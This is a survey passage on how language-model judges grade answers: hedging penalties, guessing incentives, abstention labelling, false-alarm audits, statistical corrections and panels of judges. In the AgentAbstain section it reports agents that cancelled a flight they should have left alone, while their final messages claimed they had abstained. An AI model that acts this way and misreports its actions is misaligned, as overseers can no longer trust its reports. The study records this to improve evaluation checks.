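**Deferred cases.** At the 20% limit, Qwen3-8B with search would leave about 2,600 of every 10,000 HotpotQA answers for people to check, or 7,000 with the strict correction. These cases may also be harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each Chatbot Arena comparison. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority where the system gave a verdict and 82% where it abstained, so a single reviewer would disagree with the majority on nearly one in five of the deferred cases.

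## How judges grade answers that admit uncertainty

Model judges have marked down right answers because the chatbot added that it was not sure, and most popular tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Both practices reward confident guessing. Newer tests count abstentions separately, so a judge must decide whether a hedged response still counts as an answer.

### The same answer with a hedge added

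*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test that isolates the effect of a hedge. The judges it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. EMBER used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions, and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice without changing its content, once adding an expression of certainty, such as "I am confident", and once adding a hedge, such as "I'm not sure". The expressions came from a list of 40 that language models often use. The researchers checked the new versions by hand and edited about 2% of them.

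Five judges saw the question, the accepted answers and one version of the response, and replied only "yes" or "no". The table compares plain and hedged versions of GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% → 26.3% | 82.1% → 88.6% | 2.37 → 1.84 | 0.27 → −0.29 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.3% → 11.5% | 86.5% → 88.5% | 2.49 → 2.40 | 0.14 → 0.00 |
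| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.4% → 22.6% | 85.3% → 89.8% | 1.99 → 2.02 | −0.06 → −0.26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% → 8.2% | 67.9% → 76.2% | 2.09 → 2.10 | 0.58 → 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% → 52.2% | 46.8% → 87.2% | 1.56 → 1.08 | 0.86 → −0.60 |

The hedge made all five judges more likely to reject an answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of certainty had a much smaller effect, raising rejections of right answers by at most 5 percentage points.

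The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured hedged answers. But the model's separate results for the two question sets show the usual penalty for hedging, and they match the main table only if the columns for right and wrong answers are swapped. The figures above correct for this.

Human graders were almost unaffected. Three groups of three people each graded 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain versions, 87.3% for the confident ones and 87.0% for the hedged ones. However, about 15% of the hedges were "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a strict judge could reasonably take either as declining to answer.

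EMBER also has 823 pairs of responses to instructions, with one right and one wrong in each pair. When only the right response had a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, a much smaller drop than for single answers. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. When both responses had hedges, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 4 points.

A penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses reduced its win rate to 22.8%.

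Changing the prompt gave mixed results. The paper tested Llama 3 70B with a warning that such expressions may be deceiving and with a request to reason step by step. It concludes that both changes made the judge more robust. In the paired test, the loss caused by a hedge on the right response fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. For single right answers from GPT-4, however, the loss grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

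Automated judges still misclassified some hedged answers in 2026. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used keywords and a language model to detect abstentions. Out of 100 responses, the detector labelled 13 as abstentions when most human annotators considered them answers. In most of these errors, the detector gave too much weight to hedging in a response that ended with a definite answer. The task differs from EMBER's, so this result does not show how heavily newer judges penalise a correct hedged answer.

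### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Even a judge that reads every hedge correctly can encourage guessing if the scoring rule is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this rule, abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever it believes about the possible answers.

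On some tests, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making false statements partly because developers optimise them for these tests.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model judge to score responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing invented facts. Four of the ten benchmarks use model judges, which sometimes accept a confident wrong answer and so reward guessing even more.

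The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but it does not measure how much these tests have contributed to false statements by actual models.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability p earns on average

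p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. A critic can use the same calculation to decide when a flag is worth making.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. The table shows how the threshold changes the value of the same answer.

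| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, because the harm a mistake would do, and so the right penalty, varies between uses. A single model can adapt to every penalty if the threshold is stated, whereas a cautious model may be best under one penalty and a bold model under another if it is hidden. They also want to change the scoring of established benchmarks, because developers could ignore a separate test of false statements.

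### Objections to penalty scoring

Models may not respond to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 models 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and none abstained. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions without a penalty and on 20.8% when a wrong answer lost 100 points. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models' accuracy on these questions was between 24% and 74%, so a well-calibrated model would have abstained far more often.

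This is an argument against relying on the instructions alone. The penalty can also be used as a training reward, but a fixed penalty teaches a model only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that one earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty, and proposes training a single model to follow different confidence targets.

A judge's errors also change how confident a model must be for answering to score better, on average, than abstaining. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, as in the earlier example, an answer that is right with probability p has a 0.3 + 0.6p chance of being accepted. With a stated threshold of 50%, answering scores better whenever the model's confidence is above 33%. With a threshold of 90%, answering never scores better than abstaining, even if the model is certain.

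A bias against hedges would make this worse. In EMBER, GPT-4o accepted 73.7% of the correct answers that contained a hedge. At that rate, with a threshold of 75%, a correct hedged answer would earn about −0.05 points on average, so the model would score higher by abstaining or leaving out the hedge.

Another objection is that three outcomes (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") are too few. Some errors are worse than others, and a model can also show uncertainty by leaving out a detail or asking a question. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that a test with an "I don't know" option is still better than one without it.

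### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, deducts 1 point for each wrong answer in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models its 6,000 difficult questions without search or other tools. They told the models to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong.

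A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the responses into four groups. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the accepted answer was 24.8. For this question, "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the answering model would have to check a source as "not attempted".

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

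incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions and abstained or gave a partially correct answer to the rest. It does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

The table's results for the three older models come from the 2025 test. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, so they are not directly comparable. Some figures are calculated from the published ones. The last column excludes partially correct answers.

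| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but when it gave an answer, it was about as likely as GPT-5 to be wrong. Fable 5.2 had the highest net score and accuracy in the new version, but it apparently guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

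Some other leading models guessed far less often. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model can also get a low rate by abstaining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates in the new version, at 8%. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but no real model came close to always abstaining. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

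The penalty also affects the ranking. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Claude 4.1 Opus would score about −58 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about −50, so Haiku would move ahead. However, both models might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated a threshold.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves, because its denominator includes only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. Its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, the rate becomes 12/20, or 60%.

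This could affect Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, accuracy on this test contributes 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate contributes 5%. If the index uses the two percentages directly, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14.

### Deciding whether an answer is an abstention

All of these scores depend on what the judge counts as an abstention, and the definitions differ. AA-Omniscience uses "not attempted" only when a response gives no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions, uses a much broader definition. It counts a response as an abstention if the response expresses enough uncertainty, asks for missing information or corrects a false assumption. For example, if a model is asked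 whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, replying that leopards don't have wings counts as an abstention.

The same response can therefore get different labels. "Probably 24.8, but I'm not certain" is a correct answer under the narrow definition and could be an abstention under the broad one. The narrow definition is safer when wrong answers are penalized. If a judge treated hedged wrong answers as abstentions but still gave credit for hedged right ones, a model could always avoid the penalty by hedging every guess.

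Several studies have compared judges' labels with those of human annotators. Some of the shares below are calculated from other published figures.

| Judge | Responses | Agreement with people | Abstentions found | "Abstention" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Kirichenko and colleagues) | about 150 | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| GPT-4o (Kirichenko and colleagues) | about 150 | 89% | 77% | 96% |
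| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 100 | 84% | 91% | 70% |
| *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* | 200 | 89% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 (AgentAbstain) | 200 | 98% | 100% | about 94% |

The two AbstentionBench judges agreed with people almost equally often but would give different estimates of how often a model abstains. GPT-4o missed many abstentions and rarely reported a false one, so its count would be only about 80% of the true number. Llama's missed abstentions and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so its count would be about 97% of the true number. Kirichenko and colleagues chose Llama, which was also cheaper.

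In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge found abstentions in 44% of responses and people found them in 46%. The totals were close because the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. It sometimes labelled direct answers as abstentions and missed responses that rejected a false assumption with a simple "no". In *EARS* (2026), which sorts abstentions by their cause, the best of several judges matched the human labels in 87.6% of 602 cases.

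Judges agreed most closely with people in a test of agents, which can abstain from actions as well as answers. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated pipeline to generate 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, for example because the instructions contradict each other. It passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always abstains scores zero, which avoids the problem of total abstention in AA-Omniscience.

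The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the agent's final message and decides whether the agent abstained. Three annotators labelled 200 such messages, and the judge disagreed with their majority on 4, each time reporting an abstention where the majority saw none. In a second check, with annotators from outside the research team, it disagreed on 2 of 80 messages, once in each direction.

The prompt may have made the judge's task easier, because it listed the signs of abstention for each kind of problem and gave both the kind in the task and whether the agent should have abstained. In a test of 200 items, removing the kind of problem from the prompt changed only about 1.5% of verdicts, but the test did not examine the effect of removing the expected behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues also show their judge whether abstention was appropriate. Either judge could be biased towards reporting the behaviour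 it was told to expect.

A final message can also misrepresent what an agent did. In 115 runs, the judge counted the agent's message as an abstention even though the agent had already taken an action it should have withheld. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Liu and colleagues therefore also use a simple program to check the record of the agent's actions, which kept 98 of these runs from passing. The other 17 passed because the benchmark relies on the judge alone for tasks that ask only for information.

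The choice of judge still affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.4% of the pairs with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.2% with GLM-5. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 97.1% of the labelled messages, GLM-5 on 94.2% and Haiku on 87.7%.

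## Telling a false alarm from a correct finding

Researchers need to know which work is sound to count false alarms. They usually rely on labels, such as a human's verdict, the result of a test suite or a record of the errors they planted. If faulty work is labelled sound, a judge that finds the fault appears to have raised a false alarm. In one audit of apparent false alarms, almost all were correct findings, while in another, most were plain mistakes.

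### Two audits with opposite results

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied judges that check answers against source documents. For each of 300 questions, a model changed one fact in the supporting passages. For example, it changed the increase in league attendance attributed to basketball player Caitlin Clark's first professional season from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

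The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, but the judges had to flag any factual error. In the main analysis, the judges gave 1,087 verdicts on answers that had avoided the planted error. They flagged an error in 209 of those verdicts, an apparent false-alarm rate of 19%.

A reviewer checked 25 of these flags and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error. For example, one answer avoided the planted error but attributed a lease-accounting rule to the US securities regulator instead of the accounting standards board named in the source. In 2 other cases the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear.

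Of the 209 flags, 176 were on responses that refused to answer or reported conflicting evidence. One such response said that some passages claimed National Dog Month discouraged adoption, which was true of the altered passages but not of the originals. Selvam and Ghosh counted flags on such responses as correct but acknowledge that a narrower reading would treat some as artefacts of the experiment. The judges raised no flags in their 42 verdicts on responses that gave the original fact despite the altered passages.

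Mazaheri and Mazaheri found the opposite in a hand audit for their study of earlier checks and repairs. They examined 50 flags that Ministral-3-14B had raised on mathematical solutions whose every step human annotators had marked correct. They judged 41 flags wrong and 8 defensible, because a strict reader could call the step incomplete. The remaining flag seemed to identify a real error that the annotators had missed. Seven of the 8 defensible flags were among the 20 flags for logical errors, and none of the 21 flags for arithmetic or algebra errors was defensible.

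The main difference is what the labels covered. The mathematical labels recorded whether any step was wrong, which is also what the judge was asked. Selvam and Ghosh's labels covered less than their judges were asked about, so an answer could be labelled sound and still contain an error. The tasks and judges differed too. Ministral, a small model, had to check reasoning without extended thinking, while the other judges were larger commercial models that compared answers with supplied passages.

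Bad labels also distort the results of good judges more than those of poor ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items labelled sound are really faulty, and a judge detects 90% of faults. It will correctly flag 18 of the 20, but these will count as false alarms. If it also flags 60% of the truly sound items, those 18 are only 3% of its apparent false alarms. If it flags 1% of the truly sound items, the 18 are about 65% of its apparent false alarms, and its measured false-alarm rate is 2.8% instead of 1%. This may partly explain why correcting the labels in Farrag's code-review study lowered the newer models' false-alarm rate so much.

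Both audits were small, but chance cannot explain the gap between them. No false alarms in 25 flags is consistent with a true share of up to about 12%, and 41 in 50 with a share of 69% to 90%. However, Selvam and Ghosh's sample underrepresented refusals, which made up 130 of the 209 flags and only 8 of the 25 reviewed. With so few checked, up to 31% of the flags on refusals could still be false alarms. Each audit also relied on one person's judgment, and the mathematical one covered a single model and prompt.

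### Faulty tests and faulty human labels

Studies of code often use test results as the label. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions without running them. They then compared the verdicts with the results of the tests in CoderEval, a set of 460 programming problems.

Crupi and colleagues first checked the tests. For 59 problems, the benchmark's own reference solution failed them. For another 27, a function that was empty or returned a trivial value passed. They removed all 86 problems, almost a fifth of the benchmark.

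Some bad tests remained. The paper examined 15 rejections of passing programs from each judge and reported that "a few" of the programs were actually wrong, but it gives no count. Most of the rejections were the judges' mistakes. In a third of them, the judge criticised code that was not in the function or said that a requirement was missing when the function met it.

Labels can also inflate the miss rate. Crupi and colleagues attributed 27% of the cases where a judge accepted a failing program to ambiguous requirements, so the judge may have followed a reasonable reading that the tests did not allow. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 9 apparent misses and found that in 3 of them, the answer had not really repeated the planted error.

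Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if we treat these labels as the truth, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator. Suppose 60% of answers are right, a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the annotator mislabels 5% of each kind at random. Measured against the annotator's labels, the judge appears to accept 92% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. If the judge and the annotator misjudge the same answers, the judge can instead look better than it is.

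### Correcting a reported pass rate

Even with perfect labels for testing the judge, its errors distort the scores it gives to other systems. Most judges in Jain and colleagues' study accepted more than 96% of the valid code feedback and more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a judge accepts exactly 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. If 60% of a system's answers are right, the judge will on average report a pass rate of

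0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876

A system that is right 60% of the time scores 87.6%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 89.7%, so a real improvement of 10 percentage points raises the score by only about 2.

One can work backwards if the judge's two acceptance rates are known. Let A be its acceptance rate for right answers, B its acceptance rate for wrong ones, θ the true accuracy and r the reported pass rate. Then

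r = θA + (1 − θ)B

Subtracting B from both sides gives r − B = θ(A − B), so

θ = (r − B) / (A − B)

In the example, this is (0.876 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.126 / 0.21, or 60%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with newer methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for fault rates:

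fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that decided whether two review comments made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. At those error rates, the correction barely changes a raw match rate of 20% but lowers one of 5% to about 2%.

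A company may only need to know whether a system's fault rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. If a judge detects 80% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a 10% limit on real faults becomes a 12.5% limit on flags (0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10). The system passes if its flag rate is far enough below 12.5% to rule out luck.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

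In practice, one has to estimate A and B from a set of labelled answers, and dividing by A − B magnifies any error in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × B(1 − B)/m₀ + θ² × A(1 − A)/m₁] / (A − B)²

Here n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and right answers. The table applies the formula to a system with a true accuracy of 60%, using 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind. The margin is for a 95% confidence interval.

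| Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Reported pass rate | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 75% | 87.6% | ±22 points |
| 90% | 30% | 66.0% | ±10 points |
| 95% | 10% | 61.0% | ±5 points |

If people labelled 200 of the system's answers chosen at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points, so the first two judges add nothing to what the same amount of labelling could show without them. The paper's formula implies that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of answer must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can give a smaller margin than human labels alone, even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

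The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' scores with workers' ratings, also found that calibration removed almost all of the average bias but did not consistently improve precision over using the human labels alone.

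Choosing which answers to label can reduce the margin. In the first row of the table, the estimate of B contributes about twice as much variance as the estimate of A, so extra labels for wrong answers help more than extra labels for right ones.

### When the correction fails

If a judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, A − B is close to zero and the corrected figure can be almost anything, including an impossible value. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to find recommended items that were not in a shop's or website's catalogue. For film recommendations, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only 3 labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

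*Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that if a judge with a low detection rate reports no faults, no correction can recover the true fault rate without independent human checks.

The error rates can also change from one dataset to the next. In the recommender study, the judge was wrong on 2% of items from the film catalogue, 8% from Yelp and 22% from Amazon. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in the labelled data, but on a new dataset it accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If half of the new answers are right, the judge accepts 70% of them, and a correction based on the old error rates estimates that 67% are right, when the true share is 50%.

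Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can reverse a comparison between two models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. But the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (A − B was 0.09), and did better with Qwen's (0.38).

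Fiedler also tested an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the accuracy that people measured on a model's labelled answers:

estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (judge's pass rate on new answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

The weight λ falls towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points. The last two methods used the same number of labels.

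| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same A and B for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate A and B | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated its lead. The shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the difference in the judge's performance on the two models could have been chance. The models were almost equally accurate, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

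*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* views the correction more favourably because it considers a different change. It assumes that A and B stay fixed while the share of right answers varies, and shows that the correction is then unbiased but methods related to PPI++ are not. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the errors cancel when 75% of the answers are right. If the labelled answers have that mix, a method that adjusts only for the average error would make no adjustment. On a new set where half of the answers are right, it would report 60%, while the correction would give the true figure of 50%.

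The correction is the safer of the two when only the mix of right and wrong answers is likely to change. Fiedler's results suggest that comparing different models requires fresh labels for each, because a judge may assess some models more accurately than others.

### What a sound test of a judge contains

A test for false alarms needs items that people have verified as sound, using the same standard as the judge. If the judge has to flag any error, it isn't enough to check that an item lacks one planted error. Showing that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 sound items with none flagged.

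It also needs **verified faulty items**, because a low false-alarm rate means little without a detection rate. Recording what is wrong with each item lets evaluators check whether the judge found the actual fault.

Finally, someone should check the cases where the judge and the label disagree, both work labelled sound that the judge flagged and work labelled faulty that it passed. Checking only the first kind favours the judge, because any label that changes removes a false alarm. A sample of the agreements also needs checking, because the judge and the label can both be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 31 answers that both had passed and found no missed errors.

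The reviewers should preferably decide before they see the judge's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. For published results, Fiedler recommends reporting whether the scores are raw or corrected, both of the judge's error rates, their confidence intervals and whether the labels came from the same models as the scores.

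### Comparing a judge with human annotators

Some work has no verifiable answer, and careful people disagree about it. A judge that matches the majority 80% of the time may then be poor or excellent, depending on how often a person would match it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

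1. Set aside one annotator. On each item, measure how well the judge and this annotator each agree with the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because human work costs more. The judge wins if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
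4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and an annotator tie on 80 of 100 items, the judge does better on 8 and the annotator does better on 12. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 88% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 92%. The judge clearly wins with an allowance of 20 points, but the result is not statistically significant with 10. The outcome can therefore depend on the allowance, which is a decision about how much quality to give up for a lower cost.

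Calderon and colleagues tested six models, now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

The basic test does not separate false alarms from misses, which is a weakness when faults are rare. For example, 5 of 100 items might be faulty, and annotators might detect 80% of the faults and wrongly flag 5% of the sound items. A judge that never flags anything would then do worse than an annotator on about 4 items and better on about 5, so it could pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for such unbalanced data.

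Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that does not require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws several human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's and compares agreement among the labels before and after the replacement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. The measure corrects for agreement expected by chance, so the judge that never flags would fail. In the example, with three labels per item, agreement would fall by about 0.18, from 0.33 to 0.15, much more than the permitted 0.07.

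Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They recommend it only where agreement between human annotators is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators' judgments have too little in common for a judge to match.

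A judge's overall result can hide differences between easy and disputed items. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) therefore group items by how much people agree on them and compare the judge with a held-out person within each group.

These comparisons all measure agreement with human annotators. If most annotators miss the same fault, a judge that finds it will score lower than one that also misses it.

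## Panels and second checks that filter findings

Checking each flag again before anyone acts on it can remove false alarms. The second check can be another judge's verdict, or it can be evidence that no judge can get by reading, such as the result of a test run. Panels of judges help much less than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Checks that bring in new evidence can do better, but only for the faults they can reveal.

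### Three voting rules

A panel needs a rule that turns its votes into one verdict. It can flag an item when every judge flags it (unanimity), when more than half do (majority), or when at least one does. Suppose three judges each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 90%, and their errors are independent. A panel that requires unanimity would then flag 0.1% of sound items (0.1³) and 72.9% of faulty ones (0.9³). One that requires a majority would flag 2.8% of sound items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) and 97.2% of faulty ones. If one vote is enough, the panel would flag 27.1% of sound items (1 − 0.9³) and 99.9% of faulty ones (1 − 0.1³).

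In the right half of the table, the runs are no longer assumed to be independent. Half of each run's errors are assumed to be shared, so all three runs flag the same 5% of sound items and pass the same 5% of faulty ones. Precision is calculated for a base rate of 2%.

| Rule for flagging | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Detection rate, half shared | False-alarm rate, half shared | Precision, half shared |
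|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 90% | 10% | 16% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Unanimity | 72.9% | 0.1% | 94% | 80.8% | 5.0% | 25% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | 41% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 25% |
| One vote enough | 99.9% | 27.1% | 7% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 9% |

When the runs' errors are independent, every rule improves discrimination. A single run has a d′ of 2.56, a majority 3.82 and the other two rules 3.70. Unanimity also raises the threshold for flagging. This suits a company such as MagicSchool, which uses unanimous panels to monitor its AI products for schools. But when the runs share errors, unanimity loses most of its advantage, and adding more runs would never bring its false-alarm rate below 5%.

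### Judges repeat one another's errors

Real judges share many of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

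effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. If φ stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items in the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when Kohli gave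 them access to the correct answers.

This comparison is a little unfair to panels. The best judge varied across datasets, and a user without labelled data cannot know which one to pick. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main dataset, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Some shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed strongly on a third of the items. But Kohli estimates that difficulty measured by such disagreement explains only 7% of the gap on that dataset, or 14% with a finer measure.

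Judges that work differently can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary language models with Jev and pplx-decider, two decision models that return probabilities instead of text. They took pplx-decider's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets of graded work and had the language models judge the same 84 items. Of the 252 resulting verdicts, 218 repeated pplx-decider's wrong answer, compared with 120.7 expected if the errors were independent. For Jev's most confident errors, the count was 242, compared with 126.7 expected. The expected numbers account for a model's general harshness because they use the rate at which it gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label.

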